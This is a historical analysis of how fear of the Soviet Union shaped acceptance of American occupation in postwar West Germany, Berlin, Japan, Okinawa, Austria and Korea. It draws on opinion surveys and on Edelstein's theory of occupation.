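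Merritt and Merritt find that the attitudes of refugees and other newcomers to the American Zone differed little from those of the natives. At the census of October 1946, 16.2 per cent of the zone's population had fled the Soviet zone, been driven out of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and other countries, or been otherwise displaced. Many had seen the Red Army arrive, and if that experience led people to accept American rule, the newcomers should have stood out politically. The natives also did not treat the expulsions as a Soviet crime. In March 1946 about half blamed the Allies in general, a desire for revenge, or hatred of Germans in eastern Europe, and 29 per cent blamed Hitler or the Nazi government.

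Rumours of war are better evidence that people were anxious. The share of people in the zone who reported hearing that another war was coming rose from about 10 per cent in mid-February 1946 to 33 per cent by late March. Winston Churchill's "iron curtain" speech, given between the two surveys, may explain the jump. But people could fear a war between the United States and the Soviet Union without fearing Soviet conquest, because American bases could make Germany a battlefield. Only 2 per cent of people in the zone reported hearing in November 1946 that the Soviet Union would take over more of Germany, a rumour closer to Edelstein's argument. War rumours were also less common in Berlin (20 per cent in April) than in the zone (34 per cent).

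People in the American zone had not always ranked communism as the worst option. When OMGUS asked them in late 1945 to choose between living under communism and under National Socialism, more chose communism, according to an OMGUS summary of trends. Some of them were surely giving American officers the safer answer. A year later, 66 per cent rejected both. By February 1949, 43 per cent chose National Socialism and only 2 per cent communism. Hostility to communism was clearly growing, but in 1945 and 1946 it was not yet strong enough to be the main reason people put up with the Americans.

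### The blockade of Berlin

In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones. On 24 June the Soviet Union, citing the reform as justification, closed the roads and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. More than two million people there now depended on supplies flown in by American and British aircraft. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, but the Western powers continued the airlift well after that to build up stocks.

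OMGUS interviewed 300 West Berliners between 19 and 21 July, and 98 per cent said that the Western powers were right to stay in the city. Even allowing for polite answers, this is a large majority. People were much less sure that the airlift would work. Although 84 per cent thought it could bring enough food for the moment, 52 per cent doubted that it could supply the city through the winter. However, 86 per cent expected the blockade to end before then.

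Berliners were wrong about the blockade and too pessimistic about the airlift. By October, 71 per cent expected the blockade to last all winter, but 89 per cent now thought the airlift could cope. In July, 43 per cent had said they would leave Berlin if they could, and by October this had fallen to 30 per cent. More than half of the households surveyed in October had no heating fuel, and a third had no candles or lamps for power cuts. Even so, 61 per cent said their mood was the same as before the blockade.

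Pollsters asked Berliners directly what they thought would happen without the Americans. In late July, 86 per cent of a sample of 284 said that an American departure would affect their own lives, and about half expressed a basic fear of the Russians. The Soviet Union had offered to feed the whole city, but 92 per cent wanted the airlift to continue. Of the sample, 40 per cent said they had no confidence in the Russians or that the Russians did not keep their word, and 38 per cent thought the Soviet Union could not feed everyone even if it tried. In September, 88 per cent preferred their present hardships to a united city under the Socialist Unity Party, while only 4 per cent preferred the united city.

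In terms of the decision rule, most West Berliners believed that conquest was likely if the Americans left (a high q0), that it would be very harmful (a high H), and increasingly that the Americans could prevent it (a low q1). The last belief changed most over the summer. But support for the American presence was already almost unanimous in July, when half the city doubted that the airlift could last. People apparently wanted the Americans to stay even when they were not confident of being saved, perhaps because conquest would be so bad that even a modest chance of protection was worth having.

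Berliners also did not need to think the Americans were kind. In July, the largest group, 43 per cent, thought the United States cared more about strengthening its own power than about Berliners' welfare. This fits Edelstein's view of occupiers as self-interested protectors. If the Americans had their own reasons to hold Berlin, Berliners could expect them to stay, and 89 per cent did, up from 74 per cent in October 1947, before the blockade.

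Some Berliners wanted the Americans to take bigger risks. In October 1948, 58 per cent favoured a more forceful response to the Soviet Union, and 46 per cent wanted the West to act even if it meant war. Half preferred to avoid war even if the blockade continued. Most believed that the United States would win a war, which may have made them less afraid of one.

West Berliners also acted on these opinions. In December 1948, 86 per cent of eligible voters in the western sectors took part in a city election that the Socialist Unity Party had told them to boycott. Turnout does not measure support for an occupier, but turnout this high is hard to explain if people were only keeping quiet. Unlike survey respondents, voters also did not have to please an interviewer.

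### Berlin, the American Zone and McCloy's recollection

McCloy remembered Berliners as far less critical of the Americans than people in the American zone, but he took office only in 1949, after the airlift had made the Americans heroes in the city. The survey figures that Merritt and Merritt report for both places allow a better comparison.

| Opinion | Date | American Zone | West Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
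| The occupation is not a national humiliation | April 1946 | 59% | 70% |
| The Americans have furthered recovery | April 1946 | 60% | 90% |
| The Americans will stay in Berlin | August 1948 | 71% | 87% |
| The airlift can maintain food rations | Summer 1948 | 56% | 84% |
| The West is putting all its might into the airlift | Summer 1948 | 88% | 75% |
| War is likely within ten years | Summer 1948 | 67% | 82% |
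| All four powers should withdraw from Germany | August 1948 | 39% | 51% |

McCloy was broadly right that Berlin was friendlier, but the gap already existed in 1946, so the blockade did not create it. Berliners did find fault with the Americans. They were less likely than people in the zone to think that the West was doing everything it could. The share who wanted more done rose from 22 per cent in July 1948 to 34 per cent in October, partly because the airlift's success had raised their expectations.

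The last row is the hardest to reconcile with McCloy's account. In August 1948, in the third month of the blockade, OMGUS asked about a Soviet proposal for all four powers to leave Germany. Half of West Berliners hoped it would happen, compared with 39 per cent of people in the zone, where 49 per cent distrusted the idea.

This need not contradict the 98 per cent who wanted the West to stay in Berlin. That question took the Soviet presence for granted, while the proposal would have removed the Soviet troops surrounding the city as well as the Americans defending it. If the Soviets left, the chance of conquest would fall and American protection would matter less. Berliners had the most to gain from this. People in the zone who distrusted the proposal may have feared that the Red Army would come back once the Americans had crossed the Atlantic. On this reading, both groups accepted the Americans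 only because the Soviets were there, as Edelstein's bargain predicts. A simpler reading is that many Germans wanted their country back and wanted every foreign army to leave.

People in the zone and in West Berlin also gave different reasons for wanting the West to stay in the city. In the zone, 45 per cent said that a withdrawal would be a victory for communism. In West Berlin, 58 per cent spoke of drastic consequences for Berliners. Whether people felt personally in danger may matter more than how strongly they disliked communism.

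### Currency reform, food and the Marshall Plan

In the American Zone, opinion of the Americans improved in 1948 as the Soviet threat became more visible. According to a summary of trends by OMGUS, the share who thought that the United States had furthered reconstruction rose from 39 per cent in November 1947 to 63 per cent in August 1948. The currency reform may explain more of this rise than the blockade, which began in the same month, because the reform changed daily life far more. Shops filled with goods, and the share of people in the zone who named food as their greatest worry fell from 54 per cent in April to 19 per cent in July. About nine in ten approved of the reform, even though many now worried about money instead.

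The zone's figures therefore cannot show whether people warmed to the Americans because they feared the Soviets or because they were eating better. Neither event seems to have started the recovery in approval, which had already climbed to 55 per cent in January 1948, five months before both. OMGUS suggested the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for rebuilding Europe, as a possible reason for that rise.

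The case of Berlin partly separates the effect of prosperity from that of a common enemy. The new currency did not bring prosperity there, because the blockade began almost at once. In the following weeks 47 per cent of West Berliners still named food as a chief worry, and in July 48 per cent said they were eating less well than before. Support for the American presence was nevertheless nearly unanimous, so better living conditions cannot explain it. Gratitude for the airlift might, because Berliners could hear the aircraft bringing their food. But the food came by air only because the Soviet Union had closed the roads, so the material help was itself protection from the common enemy.

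Other evidence from the zone favours material explanations. In July 1948 OMGUS asked people who had heard of the plan to create a West German state what its advantages were. Of these, 36 per cent named better living conditions, 14 per cent a step towards independence, and only 8 per cent a barrier to communism. When people listed their chief worries, they named food, clothing, money and missing relatives. Fewer than 5 per cent in the zone mentioned a general concern about the future.

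These were open questions, which show what is on people's minds. Questions that mentioned communism got very different answers. In the same month, 95 per cent of respondents in the zone preferred a democratic government for western Germany alone, while only 1 per cent preferred a communist government for the whole country. Most people evidently opposed communism but did not think about it much. They would probably have objected strongly to a Soviet takeover, but from day to day they judged the occupation by what it did for them.

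The survey on withdrawal also supports this. Most people in the zone had doubts about all four powers leaving, but those who thought that the Americans had hindered reconstruction favoured it by 58 per cent to 35. These people lived as close to the Soviet Union as their neighbours did, but had a lower opinion of what the occupation was achieving. This is consistent with the decision rule, since a person who expects more harm from the occupation needs a bigger threat to justify it.

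One trend counts against the idea that acceptance of foreign rule grows with the threat. OMGUS repeatedly asked people to choose among four views of reconstruction, one of which was that the Americans should rebuild Germany quickly to protect it from communism. Support for this view fell from 57 per cent in January 1948 to 49 per cent in February 1949, during the Berlin blockade. Over the same period, the share who wanted Germans to rebuild their country without Allied interference rose from 16 to 20 per cent. These changes are small, and recovery may have made quick help seem less urgent, but they do not suggest that the crisis in Berlin made people elsewhere more eager for American direction.

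### American efforts to spread the fear

The Americans tried to shape German opinion of the Soviet Union. They licensed newspapers, broadcast the Voice of America and published pamphlets, and more of this material attacked Moscow as the Cold War deepened. OMGUS tested the pamphlets on groups of readers. About 77 per cent finished one on the communist takeover of Hungary, compared with 35 per cent for a later, less popular one.

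The survey unit that measured what Germans thought of the Soviet Union sometimes also advised on propaganda to shape those opinions. In December 1947 a conference of the four powers' foreign ministers in London broke down, and a small panel of Berliners told interviewers that events were happening apart from the German people. The unit's report recommended explaining the principles behind the American position, so that some Germans might come to blame the failure on Russian refusals instead of on disagreement among the Allies.

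Many Germans were easy to persuade. A report of April 1948 found that people in the zone held strong opinions about Russia but knew little about it, and that when in doubt they tended to pick the "fact" least favourable to Russia. Years of Nazi propaganda and the stories of soldiers and refugees had prepared them. Merritt and Merritt think the American campaign activated an existing hostility.

They also think it did harm, because fighting communism took priority over rooting out Nazism. The military government relaxed its screening of former Nazis because it wanted competent officials. Merritt and Merritt accept that this may have been necessary to protect democracy, but they see less concrete evidence of a communist threat to western Germany than people assumed at the time. If they are right, the Americans exaggerated a real threat in the zone, though they had little need to exaggerate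 in Berlin, where the Soviet Union had cut off the city's food. The Western currency reform had given the Soviet Union a pretext, but it made its own decision to blockade two million people.

### From occupation to alliance, 1949–1955

The Federal Republic of Germany was established in September 1949 but was not yet independent. American, British and French high commissions replaced the military governments and kept control of foreign policy and defence. The American commission, HICOG, continued the surveys. Merritt (1980), in *Political perspectives in Germany*, draws on more than 100 surveys that HICOG ran up to May 1955. The regular surveys covered about 3,000 people in the former American Zone, with separate samples in West Berlin and Bremen, and from 1951 they covered all of West Germany. Merritt describes the direction of opinion but gives few figures, so it is harder to judge how strong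 these opinions were.

In a German survey of June 1950, 49 per cent of those who had lived in the American Zone called their experiences of the occupation unpleasant, 15 per cent called them pleasant, and the rest had noticed nothing in particular. In the British zone 37 per cent had unpleasant memories, in the French zone 65 per cent and in the Soviet zone 95 per cent. The Soviet zone figure comes from people who had left for the west, who were hardly a fair sample of those who had lived there. The three western zones faced the same Soviet threat, so that threat cannot explain why people remembered British rule more kindly than French. The way the occupiers treated people probably explains it, as it did in Galicia and Volhynia during the war.

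The HICOG surveys found that West Germans disliked the Soviet Union about as much as they were attached to the West, and especially to the United States. They also resented being supervised, and Merritt thinks the remaining Allied controls bothered them more than anything else about their political situation. People who feared the Soviet Union still wanted to govern themselves, and the fear gave them an argument for doing so. Many felt that if the West wanted the Federal Republic as an ally against communism, it should stop imposing restrictions on it and treat the Nazi era as a closed matter.

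The argument over rearmament strengthened this bargaining position. Between 1946 and 1950 the US State Department repeatedly promised to keep Germany disarmed. Goldberg (2012) shows in *Reversal of Policy* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were meanwhile planning to arm it against the Soviet Union, at first without the State Department's knowledge. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 settled that West Germany would rearm, but not how or when.

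At first, five years after a catastrophic war, West Germans were hostile to having an independent army again. According to Merritt, however, many recognized that nobody could defend their country without German troops, and they warmed to the idea of contributing units to a European force. Support for one such plan, the European Defence Community, declined as people came to suspect that France wanted to make West Germany a second-class member, even though the plan was meant to protect them from the Soviet Union. The French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. The agreements that replaced it gave West Germany a national army within NATO, which was close to what most West Germans said they preferred.

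Some West Germans longed for neutrality when they thought about the chances of a war between East and West. Merritt reports that even they considered it impractical, mainly because the United States would not permit it and because refusing to join the West would delay the end of Allied controls. Support for the alliance on those grounds is closer to acquiescence than to acceptance. Others saw real advantages in belonging to the West, but without percentages we cannot tell which group was larger.

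Reunification was the national goal West Germans cared about most, and they overwhelmingly supported it, but few would have given up the American security guarantee to achieve it. In 1948, many had liked the idea of all four armies leaving. By the early 1950s, with war in Korea and Soviet troops still in East Germany, most were unwilling to risk an American withdrawal.

The occupation of West Germany ended in May 1955, though the Allies kept some rights there and continued to control West Berlin. American troops stayed under agreements with the new state, so West Germans kept American protection without most of the foreign rule. People who had resented Allied controls for years welcomed the change.

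## Japan, Okinawa and Austria, 1945–1972

In Japan, Okinawa and Austria, Americans also governed people who had reason to fear the Soviet Union, but the fear had different effects in each place. Most Japanese cooperated with the occupation years before the Americans described it as protection. Okinawans lived under American rule for 27 years and resisted it more as time passed. Austrians feared the Soviet troops already in their country, and their main parties wanted both the Soviets and the Americans to leave.

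### Cooperation in Japan before the Cold War

The occupation of Japan began in late August 1945 under General Douglas MacArthur and met almost no resistance. American policy aimed to protect other countries from Japan rather than to defend it against the Soviet Union, which was still an American ally. The Americans disbanded the armed forces, barred about 200,000 people from public office and encouraged trade unions. They also freed communists from prison, which suggests that they were not offering Japan protection from communism.

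Edelstein explains Japan's early cooperation by another of his conditions, the need for help after a destructive war. He contrasts Japan with Korea, which American troops entered at about the same time. The war had done little damage in Korea, and Koreans, who had just escaped decades of Japanese rule, wanted independence. In Japan, the Americans also kept the emperor, who had announced the surrender, and governed through existing officials because few Americans knew the language. Most Japanese who obeyed the occupation were therefore obeying other Japanese, and some of what looked like acceptance may have been habit. Gratitude for American aid was probably not the reason, since Japan paid about twice as much towards the costs of the occupation as it received in aid, according to a figure Edelstein cites.

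A shared fear of the Soviet Union cannot explain how this cooperation began. Edelstein claims only that the fear helped the occupation continue with little opposition until 1952.

### The reverse course

In 1947 the Americans did not expect to stay that long. According to *The Problem of Security Treaty Revision* (1985), Washington proposed in July that the countries overseeing occupation policy meet in August to discuss a peace treaty. The conference never took place, partly because the Soviet Union wanted the great powers' foreign ministers to handle the treaty.

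As communist armies gained ground in China, officials in Washington began to see Japan as the strong Asian ally they had hoped China would be. They reduced the reparations they wanted from Japan, put economic recovery ahead of reform, and restricted the unions they had encouraged. Historians call this change the reverse course. President Harry Truman approved the new policy in October 1948, but it did not include the rearmament that American military chiefs wanted. Sugiyama explains that even a small Japanese army might have slowed the recovery and would have required changes to the new constitution, which renounced armed forces.

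In May 1949 MacArthur told the Japanese that a stern military occupation had gradually become "the friendly guidance of a protective power". By then they had been cooperating with the occupation for almost four years.

The new policy changed who benefited from the occupation. Conservatives, who had felt threatened by the early reforms, now had the Americans on their side. The left had welcomed many of those reforms, but MacArthur banned a general strike in February 1947, and in 1950 more than 20,000 people lost their jobs in a purge of suspected communists. The Soviet Union was an external threat, but the Americans also treated part of the Japanese population as its agents, which divided people over the occupation much as an internal threat does.

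### Yoshida and the invasion of Hokkaido

Yoshida Shigeru, the conservative prime minister for most of 1946–1954, was sceptical of the American reforms but valued American protection. In a passage of his memoirs that Edelstein quotes, he wrote that Japan's own communists were too weak to seize power. But he thought Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, would have become another East Germany or North Korea if Soviet troops had entered it. He wrote that the Japanese had "abundant reason to be grateful" to MacArthur for preventing this.

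Edelstein adds in a footnote that the gratitude may have been unwarranted. Citing the historian John Dower, he says that Stalin seems to have abandoned Japan to the United States and concentrated on central and eastern Europe.

Soviet and American documents suggest that Stalin tried to get part of Japan before giving it up. In mid-August 1945, *Draft Message from Joseph Stalin to Harry S. Truman* (Stalin, 1945) asked for the northern half of Hokkaido. The dividing line would have run between the ports of Kushiro and Rumoi, according to The Japan Times (2025). Truman refused. He replied that all the main islands would surrender to MacArthur, who would use Soviet troops only as far as he considered necessary, a condition that Stalin underlined.

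Soviet commanders kept preparing to land on Hokkaido on 24 August. Radchenko's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* describes a plan to send two regiments ashore first and then cut the island in half with two infantry divisions. On 22 August, Soviet submarines near Rumoi sank three ships carrying evacuees from Sakhalin, killing more than 1,700 people. Stalin called off the landing the same day. Radchenko thinks Stalin wanted to preserve his agreements with the Americans, which had not promised him Hokkaido, and that the atomic bomb frightened him less than people often suppose. Other historians think a second invasion was too difficult while Soviet troops were still busy in Manchuria.

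By October 1945 Stalin was talking of leaving Japan entirely to the Americans. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* (Harriman, 1945) reports Stalin's complaint that the Americans had treated the Soviet representative in Tokyo like "a piece of furniture". He said that if the United States did not want Soviet participation, it would be better for the Soviet Union "to step aside". He was demanding a role in governing Japan at the time, so this may have been a bargaining move, but no Soviet occupation force ever arrived.

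Yoshida was therefore right that an American had kept Soviet troops out of Hokkaido, but that American was Truman, who did so by letter before the occupation began. Truman's refusal does not show that the Soviet Union would have invaded if the Americans had left in 1947, and Stalin's conduct after August 1945 suggests that it probably would not have. The danger may have grown again later. Radchenko notes that Stalin came to regret his caution, and in 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's attack on the South.

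If Yoshida overestimated the danger in the years between, his case shows that a mistaken belief can be enough to make people value an occupier's protection. The belief was also reasonable. After Japan's surrender, Soviet troops seized the islands nearest Hokkaido, where 17,200 Japanese lived, and the Soviet Union held several hundred thousand captured soldiers in labour camps, some of them for years, so the Americans did not have to invent a threat. Most Japanese also could not have known what Stalin had told Harriman. The Japan Times reports that some worry about an invasion of Hokkaido persisted until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

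Living close to the Soviet Union does not seem to have affected politics in Hokkaido as it did in West Berlin. In 1947 voters there elected a Socialist governor, who stayed in office until 1959, although his party came to oppose American bases. Governors deal mostly with local matters, so this is weak evidence about how people saw the Americans.

### What Japanese leaders and the public wanted

Japanese leaders asked for American protection before Washington had decided to offer it. In September 1947 the foreign minister, Ashida Hitoshi, proposed an agreement under which the United States would defend Japan from outside attack while Japan built up its police. In the spring of 1950, before the Korean War began in June, Yoshida sent his finance minister to Washington to hint that Japan would find a way to offer bases if the Americans hesitated to ask for them. The leaders were offering bases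 partly to end the occupation, because the American military was reluctant to accept a peace treaty without them.

Japan signed a peace treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951, and a security treaty with the United States a few hours later. At the second ceremony, Prime Minister Yoshida said that the security treaty protected an "unarmed and defenseless" Japan (Yoshida 1951, *Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida's Address at Ceremony of the Signing*). The Soviet Union refused to sign the peace treaty, and the organizers had invited neither of the rival Chinese governments.

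Many Japanese had wanted a peace treaty with all of Japan's former enemies. When the newspaper *Yomiuri* polled people in the Tokyo area in April 1951, 57 per cent preferred such a treaty and 21 per cent preferred one with only a few of them. But in March, most of the 3,070 people the newspaper polled across the country had said American troops should stay after the peace.

| Group | Yes | Yes, but only for a while | No | Don't know |
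|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18.5% | 45.2% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| Salaried employees | 18.0% | 53.7% | 18.5% | 9.8% |
| Industrial workers | 19.8% | 44.0% | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Farmers and fishermen | 17.7% | 41.1% | 15.0% | 26.2% |

Nearly two-thirds wanted the troops to stay for at least some time, and most of them wanted a limit on the stay. This is close to acceptance as defined here, although the question was about troops in a self-governing country, not about foreign rule. The Korean War was under way, so fear of communism was probably near its height when the poll was taken. The country was also still under occupation, which may have made some people reluctant to answer no.

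The two polls suggest that many people wanted both American troops and a treaty the Soviet Union would sign. They could not have both, because Moscow objected to the bases. Respondents may not have noticed the conflict, or may have hoped diplomacy would make the troops unnecessary. The polls also covered different populations, since one reached only the Tokyo area.

Parliament was more willing to accept the American terms. The lower house approved the peace treaty by 307 votes to 47 and the security treaty by 289 to 71. The two governments had kept the security treaty's text secret until shortly before the signing, which gave voters little chance to judge it. The security treaty had no expiry date, did not restrict how the United States used its bases, and allowed American troops to put down large-scale riots if the Japanese government asked and an outside power was behind them.

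Over the next two decades, the Japanese came to tolerate the alliance without much enthusiasm. In *Japan's Security Policy*, Kim compares polls from 1952 to 1971 with newspaper editorials and ministers' speeches. Nearly half the public believed that the treaty protected Japan, but only a small minority thought it was the best way to do so. Most people thought Japan's new Self-Defense Forces were necessary but opposed enlarging them. Ministers, however, consistently favoured both the alliance and larger forces. Government polls from 1955 to 1957, summarized by the Council on Foreign Relations, found the public evenly divided over revising the constitution.

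Kim thinks that the Japanese seriously feared communist attack only briefly, around the outbreak of the Korean War, and that their leaders worried mainly about Japan's own weakness. This is an assumption based on the lack of Chinese or Soviet threats to Japan since 1945 rather than on survey results, and Yoshida did think Hokkaido was threatened. But it would explain why leaders kept seeking protection when the public had no particular invasion in mind.

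### The protests of 1960

The largest protests came eight years after the occupation ended, when Prime Minister Kishi Nobusuke negotiated a new security treaty. Willamette University's *AMPO* says that the new terms were better for Japan in several respects, but that students, unions and the left still opposed them. They objected to binding a country with a pacifist constitution to the United States and placing it under American nuclear protection. On 19 May 1960 police removed Socialist members who were blocking proceedings in parliament, and Kishi's party approved the treaty without them. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in the following weeks. A student, Kanba Michiko, died in a clash at the parliament building on 15 June, and the government asked President Dwight Eisenhower to call off a visit.

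Some of this anger was about Kishi, who had served in Japan's wartime cabinet and now seemed to be overriding parliament. He claimed that the people who stayed at home, whom he called the "voiceless voices," supported him. He resigned once the treaty was in force, but his party comfortably won the election that November, so most voters evidently did not share all of the protesters' views.

Many protesters also thought that American bases would draw Japan into a war. That May the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and aircraft of the same type were flying from a base near Tokyo. Someone who believes this thinks harm is more likely if the protector stays than if it leaves, so in the decision rule q1 is higher than q0 and the value of protection is negative. Warning such a person about the Soviet Union may backfire, because a more dangerous enemy makes the bases seem more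 dangerous too.

### Okinawa under American rule

The peace treaty ended American rule in most of Japan but left the United States in control of Okinawa and the smaller islands around it. American officials recognized Japan's residual sovereignty over the islands, so they did not claim them permanently, but they set no date for leaving. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the United States would stay for as long as threat and tension persisted in the Far East, a condition the Americans themselves would judge.

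In September 1947 one of Emperor Hirohito's advisers told an American diplomat that the emperor hoped the United States would keep Okinawa, perhaps on a lease of 25 to 50 years or longer. Hirohito thought the Japanese public would approve because they feared Russia. If he was right, people on the main islands were accepting foreign rule over the Okinawans, who had no say in it.

Okinawans had reasons to distrust both Japan and the United States. The battle for the island in 1945 killed perhaps a quarter of its people, and Japanese soldiers murdered some civilians and pressed others to kill themselves. Some Okinawans at first saw the Americans as liberators. But by 1951, campaigners for a return to Japan had collected the signatures of about 72 per cent of eligible voters. Some people may have signed to please their neighbours, but signing also risked displeasing the American authorities.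 Most Okinawans apparently wanted American rule to end even during the Korean War.

The way the Americans governed turned this wish into open resistance. They took farmland for bases, and in 1955 used armed troops and bulldozers to clear farmers from some of it. Protests spread across the island in 1956 after a committee of the US Congress broadly endorsed the land policy. That December, voters in Naha, the capital, elected Senaga Kamejirō mayor. The Americans regarded him as a communist and had imprisoned him. Within a year they changed the local rules so that his opponents could remove him. Voters who valued American rule mainly as protection from communism are unlikely to have chosen him.

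Okinawans could not directly elect the head of their own government until 1968. The winner, Yara Chōbyō, had promised Okinawa's immediate return to Japan. In December 1970, a crowd in the base town of Koza burned more than 70 American vehicles after an American driver hit an Okinawan man.

Okinawa suggests that long and heavy rule wears down any acceptance an occupier begins with, even if the common enemy remains. The harm of the occupation (h in the decision rule) rose as the Americans took more land and years passed without a date for their departure. But the petition of 1951 shows that many people were unwilling to accept American rule before the worst land seizures, so time was not the only cause.

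The comparison with the rest of Japan probably mattered too. After 1952 people on the main islands had an American guarantee as well as their own government. Okinawans could expect the same guarantee if they returned to Japan, so American rule gave them little extra protection. The bases also made the island a more likely target. The United States returned Okinawa on 15 May 1972, partly because it feared that keeping it would damage the alliance. It kept most of the bases, so it evidently did not need to govern the island to defend it.

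### Two kinds of occupier in Austria

Austrians could compare Soviet and Western occupiers within one country. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each held a zone, and all four shared Vienna, which lay inside the Soviet zone. Unlike Germany, Austria had a national government from the start, because Soviet forces allowed the veteran socialist Karl Renner to form one in April 1945. The Western powers suspected it was a Soviet puppet and did not recognize it until late October (Bischof, 2000, *Restoration, Not Renewal*).

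Any such suspicion was hard to maintain after the election that November. Across all four zones, the communists won only about 5 per cent of the vote, while the conservative People's Party won about 50 and the Socialists 45. The authorities had barred former Nazis from voting, which if anything should have helped the communists. But The New Republic's *Austria Blames the Soviets*, a report from Vienna in July 1948, accepts the communists' complaint that many of their leaders and supporters were still stuck abroad at the time of the election. The reporter doubted that the communists' support had since grown by more than about a percentage point, even though the party was by then fully organized.

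The conduct of Soviet troops probably explains much of this. The National WWII Museum's *The Soviet Occupation of Austria* cites an estimate that they raped between 70,000 and 100,000 women in Vienna alone. A study of one Austrian district put the share of women aged 15 to 60 who had been raped at 5.8 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent in Berlin. Soldiers also looted widely, and Time's *Austria* repeats a joke from the 1945 campaign that nobody in Austria who owned a watch was a communist. But freed forced labourers often led the looting, so Austrians may have blamed the troops for some crimes that others committed.

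Order improved from the summer of 1945, as most of the Soviet soldiers left and commanders confined the rest more strictly to barracks. By 1948 The New Republic's correspondent thought Soviet troops behaved better than any other occupier's. They rarely went out in the evenings, while American soldiers got drunk in nightclubs. But local politicians were still telling people to keep their watches by not voting communist. People still remembered how the soldiers had behaved in 1945, and years of Nazi propaganda about hordes from the east had prepared them to expect the worst.

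The Soviet occupation also cost Austria more than the American one. The Soviet Union took over some 300 factories as former German property, and the cost of the occupying armies absorbed 30 per cent of the Austrian budget in mid-1946, according to the National WWII Museum. By 1948 the share had fallen to 10 per cent and the American forces were paying their own costs, so Austrians blamed the remaining cost mainly on the Russians. Meanwhile, the United States was shipping in food.

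### Why Austrians wanted all four powers to leave

In Austria, being less feared than the Soviet Union was not enough to make people want the Americans to stay. Time found in 1946 that Austrians liked the Americans well enough but wanted to be rid of all the occupiers, "Eastern and Western alike". They feared that Russia might destroy their old culture completely, and were not sure the Americans would leave it unharmed. Two years later, The New Republic reported that all three political parties were eager for the occupation to end, the communists most of all, because Soviet troops were losing them votes.

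These are journalists' impressions, and neither article gives survey figures on the question. The Americans surveyed people in Vienna, Salzburg and Linz, but those cities could not represent the whole country. Salzburg and most of Linz were in the American zone, and the surveys missed the villages and small towns of the Soviet zone, where people knew Soviet rule best.

Austrians had practical reasons for wanting all the occupying powers to leave. The division into zones hampered trade, and the Allies supervised Austrian laws. American help was also uneven, and people living under the Soviets, the power Austrians feared, got less of it. In one American aid programme, the Soviet zone, with 27 per cent of the population, received 7,000 of the 58,000 tons of food, while the American zone, with 18 per cent, received 14,000.

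The Americans may also have been unable to protect anyone. American officers told The New Republic's correspondent that they had to hold their position in central Europe no matter what, but admitted that an attack could overwhelm them within hours. Their presence might still have deterred the Soviet Union from attacking, as it did in Berlin. But the Soviet army was already inside Austria, and the Western powers' presence gave it a reason to stay. Several Austrians told the correspondent that the United States should leave, because the moral pressure on the Soviet Union to follow would be enormous.

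Fear of communism held Austria's two main parties together. They had fought a brief civil war in 1934, and Bischof says anti-communism replaced the ideologies that had divided them. British and American officials pressed them to preserve their coalition whenever it seemed likely to break up. But this fear united Austrians with each other rather than with their occupiers, and the coalition later used that unity to negotiate the departure of all four armies.

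### The strikes of 1950

In September 1950 the Austrian government announced a pay and price agreement that raised food prices more than wages. Communist and non-communist workers went on strike across the country, including in the American zone. The Communist Party then tried to lead the movement and called a general strike for early October. Strikers blocked roads and railways, and Socialist trade unionists fought them in Vienna. Soviet authorities obstructed the police in places, but their troops did not intervene to bring down the government, and the strike soon collapsed.

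The government called the strike an attempted communist coup. Bischof says people have often exaggerated the threat in this way. The communists did have Soviet backing, and the 1948 communist coup in Czechoslovakia had made the fear plausible, but many of the strikers were angry about the price of bread.

The strike also hastened a secret programme to build the core of an Austrian army. The United States paid for it, and a few Austrian leaders planned it with American officials without consulting parliament. A shared fear had given the occupier willing partners at the top of the government, but because the programme was secret, it is not evidence of whether ordinary Austrians would have agreed.

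### Neutrality as a third option

The occupying powers could not agree on a treaty until 1955. That April, Austrian leaders went to Moscow and promised that their country would be permanently neutral, like Switzerland. Austria also agreed to pay for the property the Soviet Union would give up. The four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May, the last of their troops left that autumn, and on 26 October the Austrian parliament declared the country neutral. The Soviet Union probably wanted to keep Austria out of NATO, which West Germany had just joined.

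The decision rule compares only two options, in which the occupier stays or leaves. Neutrality adds a third, in which the feared power agrees to leave too. In the original example, the person who wants the occupier to stay faces an expected harm of 30 if only the occupier leaves and 15 if it stays. If a neutrality agreement removes both armies and lowers the chance of conquest to 0.10, the expected harm falls to 10, and the same person wants everyone to leave. The person is as afraid of conquest as before, but neutrality reduces the danger without an occupation.

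In Austria the third option was even more attractive, because people wanted the Soviet occupation to end too. West Berliners may have reasoned similarly in August 1948, when half of them hoped that all four powers would leave Germany. Many Japanese also liked the idea of neutrality, but without a Soviet promise or the means to defend themselves, most did not trust it to keep them safe.

Austrians could not be sure that Moscow would keep its word either. In November 1956, a year after leaving Austria, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in neighbouring Hungary, but they did not cross the Austrian border.

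## Korea before and after the invasion of 1950

The American occupation of southern Korea, from September 1945 to August 1948, met wide resistance, and Edelstein rates its result as only mixed. South Korea is still often listed with West Germany and Japan as a successful American occupation, because it later became a rich democracy and a close ally. Soviet troops were just across a land border throughout the occupation. If a feared neighbour were enough to make people accept foreign rule, southern Korea should have resembled West Berlin. It began to do so only when North Korea invaded in June 1950, after the occupation had ended.

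### Liberation without independence

Japan had ruled Korea as a colony since 1910. As Japan collapsed in August 1945, the United States proposed dividing the country at the 38th parallel, with Soviet troops occupying the north and American troops the south. The Soviet Union quickly agreed, and nobody consulted the Koreans, who had lived under a single state for centuries.

Koreans were already setting up a government. By the end of August a committee preparing for independence had 145 local branches, according to Kang's *Colonial Legacies and the Struggle for Social Membership in a National Community*. On 6 September its leaders proclaimed a Korean People's Republic. American troops began landing in force two days later, and most Koreans welcomed them as liberators. The Allies had promised in 1943 that Korea would become independent "in due course", but a translation circulating in Korea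 made this sound like a matter of days.

The American commander, Lieutenant General John Hodge, at first kept Japanese officials in their posts. This caused such an uproar that MacArthur had the Japanese governor-general replaced. Hodge also refused to recognize the People's Republic, whose leaders he considered too left-wing, and gave many jobs to Koreans who had served Japan. More than 80 per cent of the Korean police under the Americans had worked for the Japanese colonial government.

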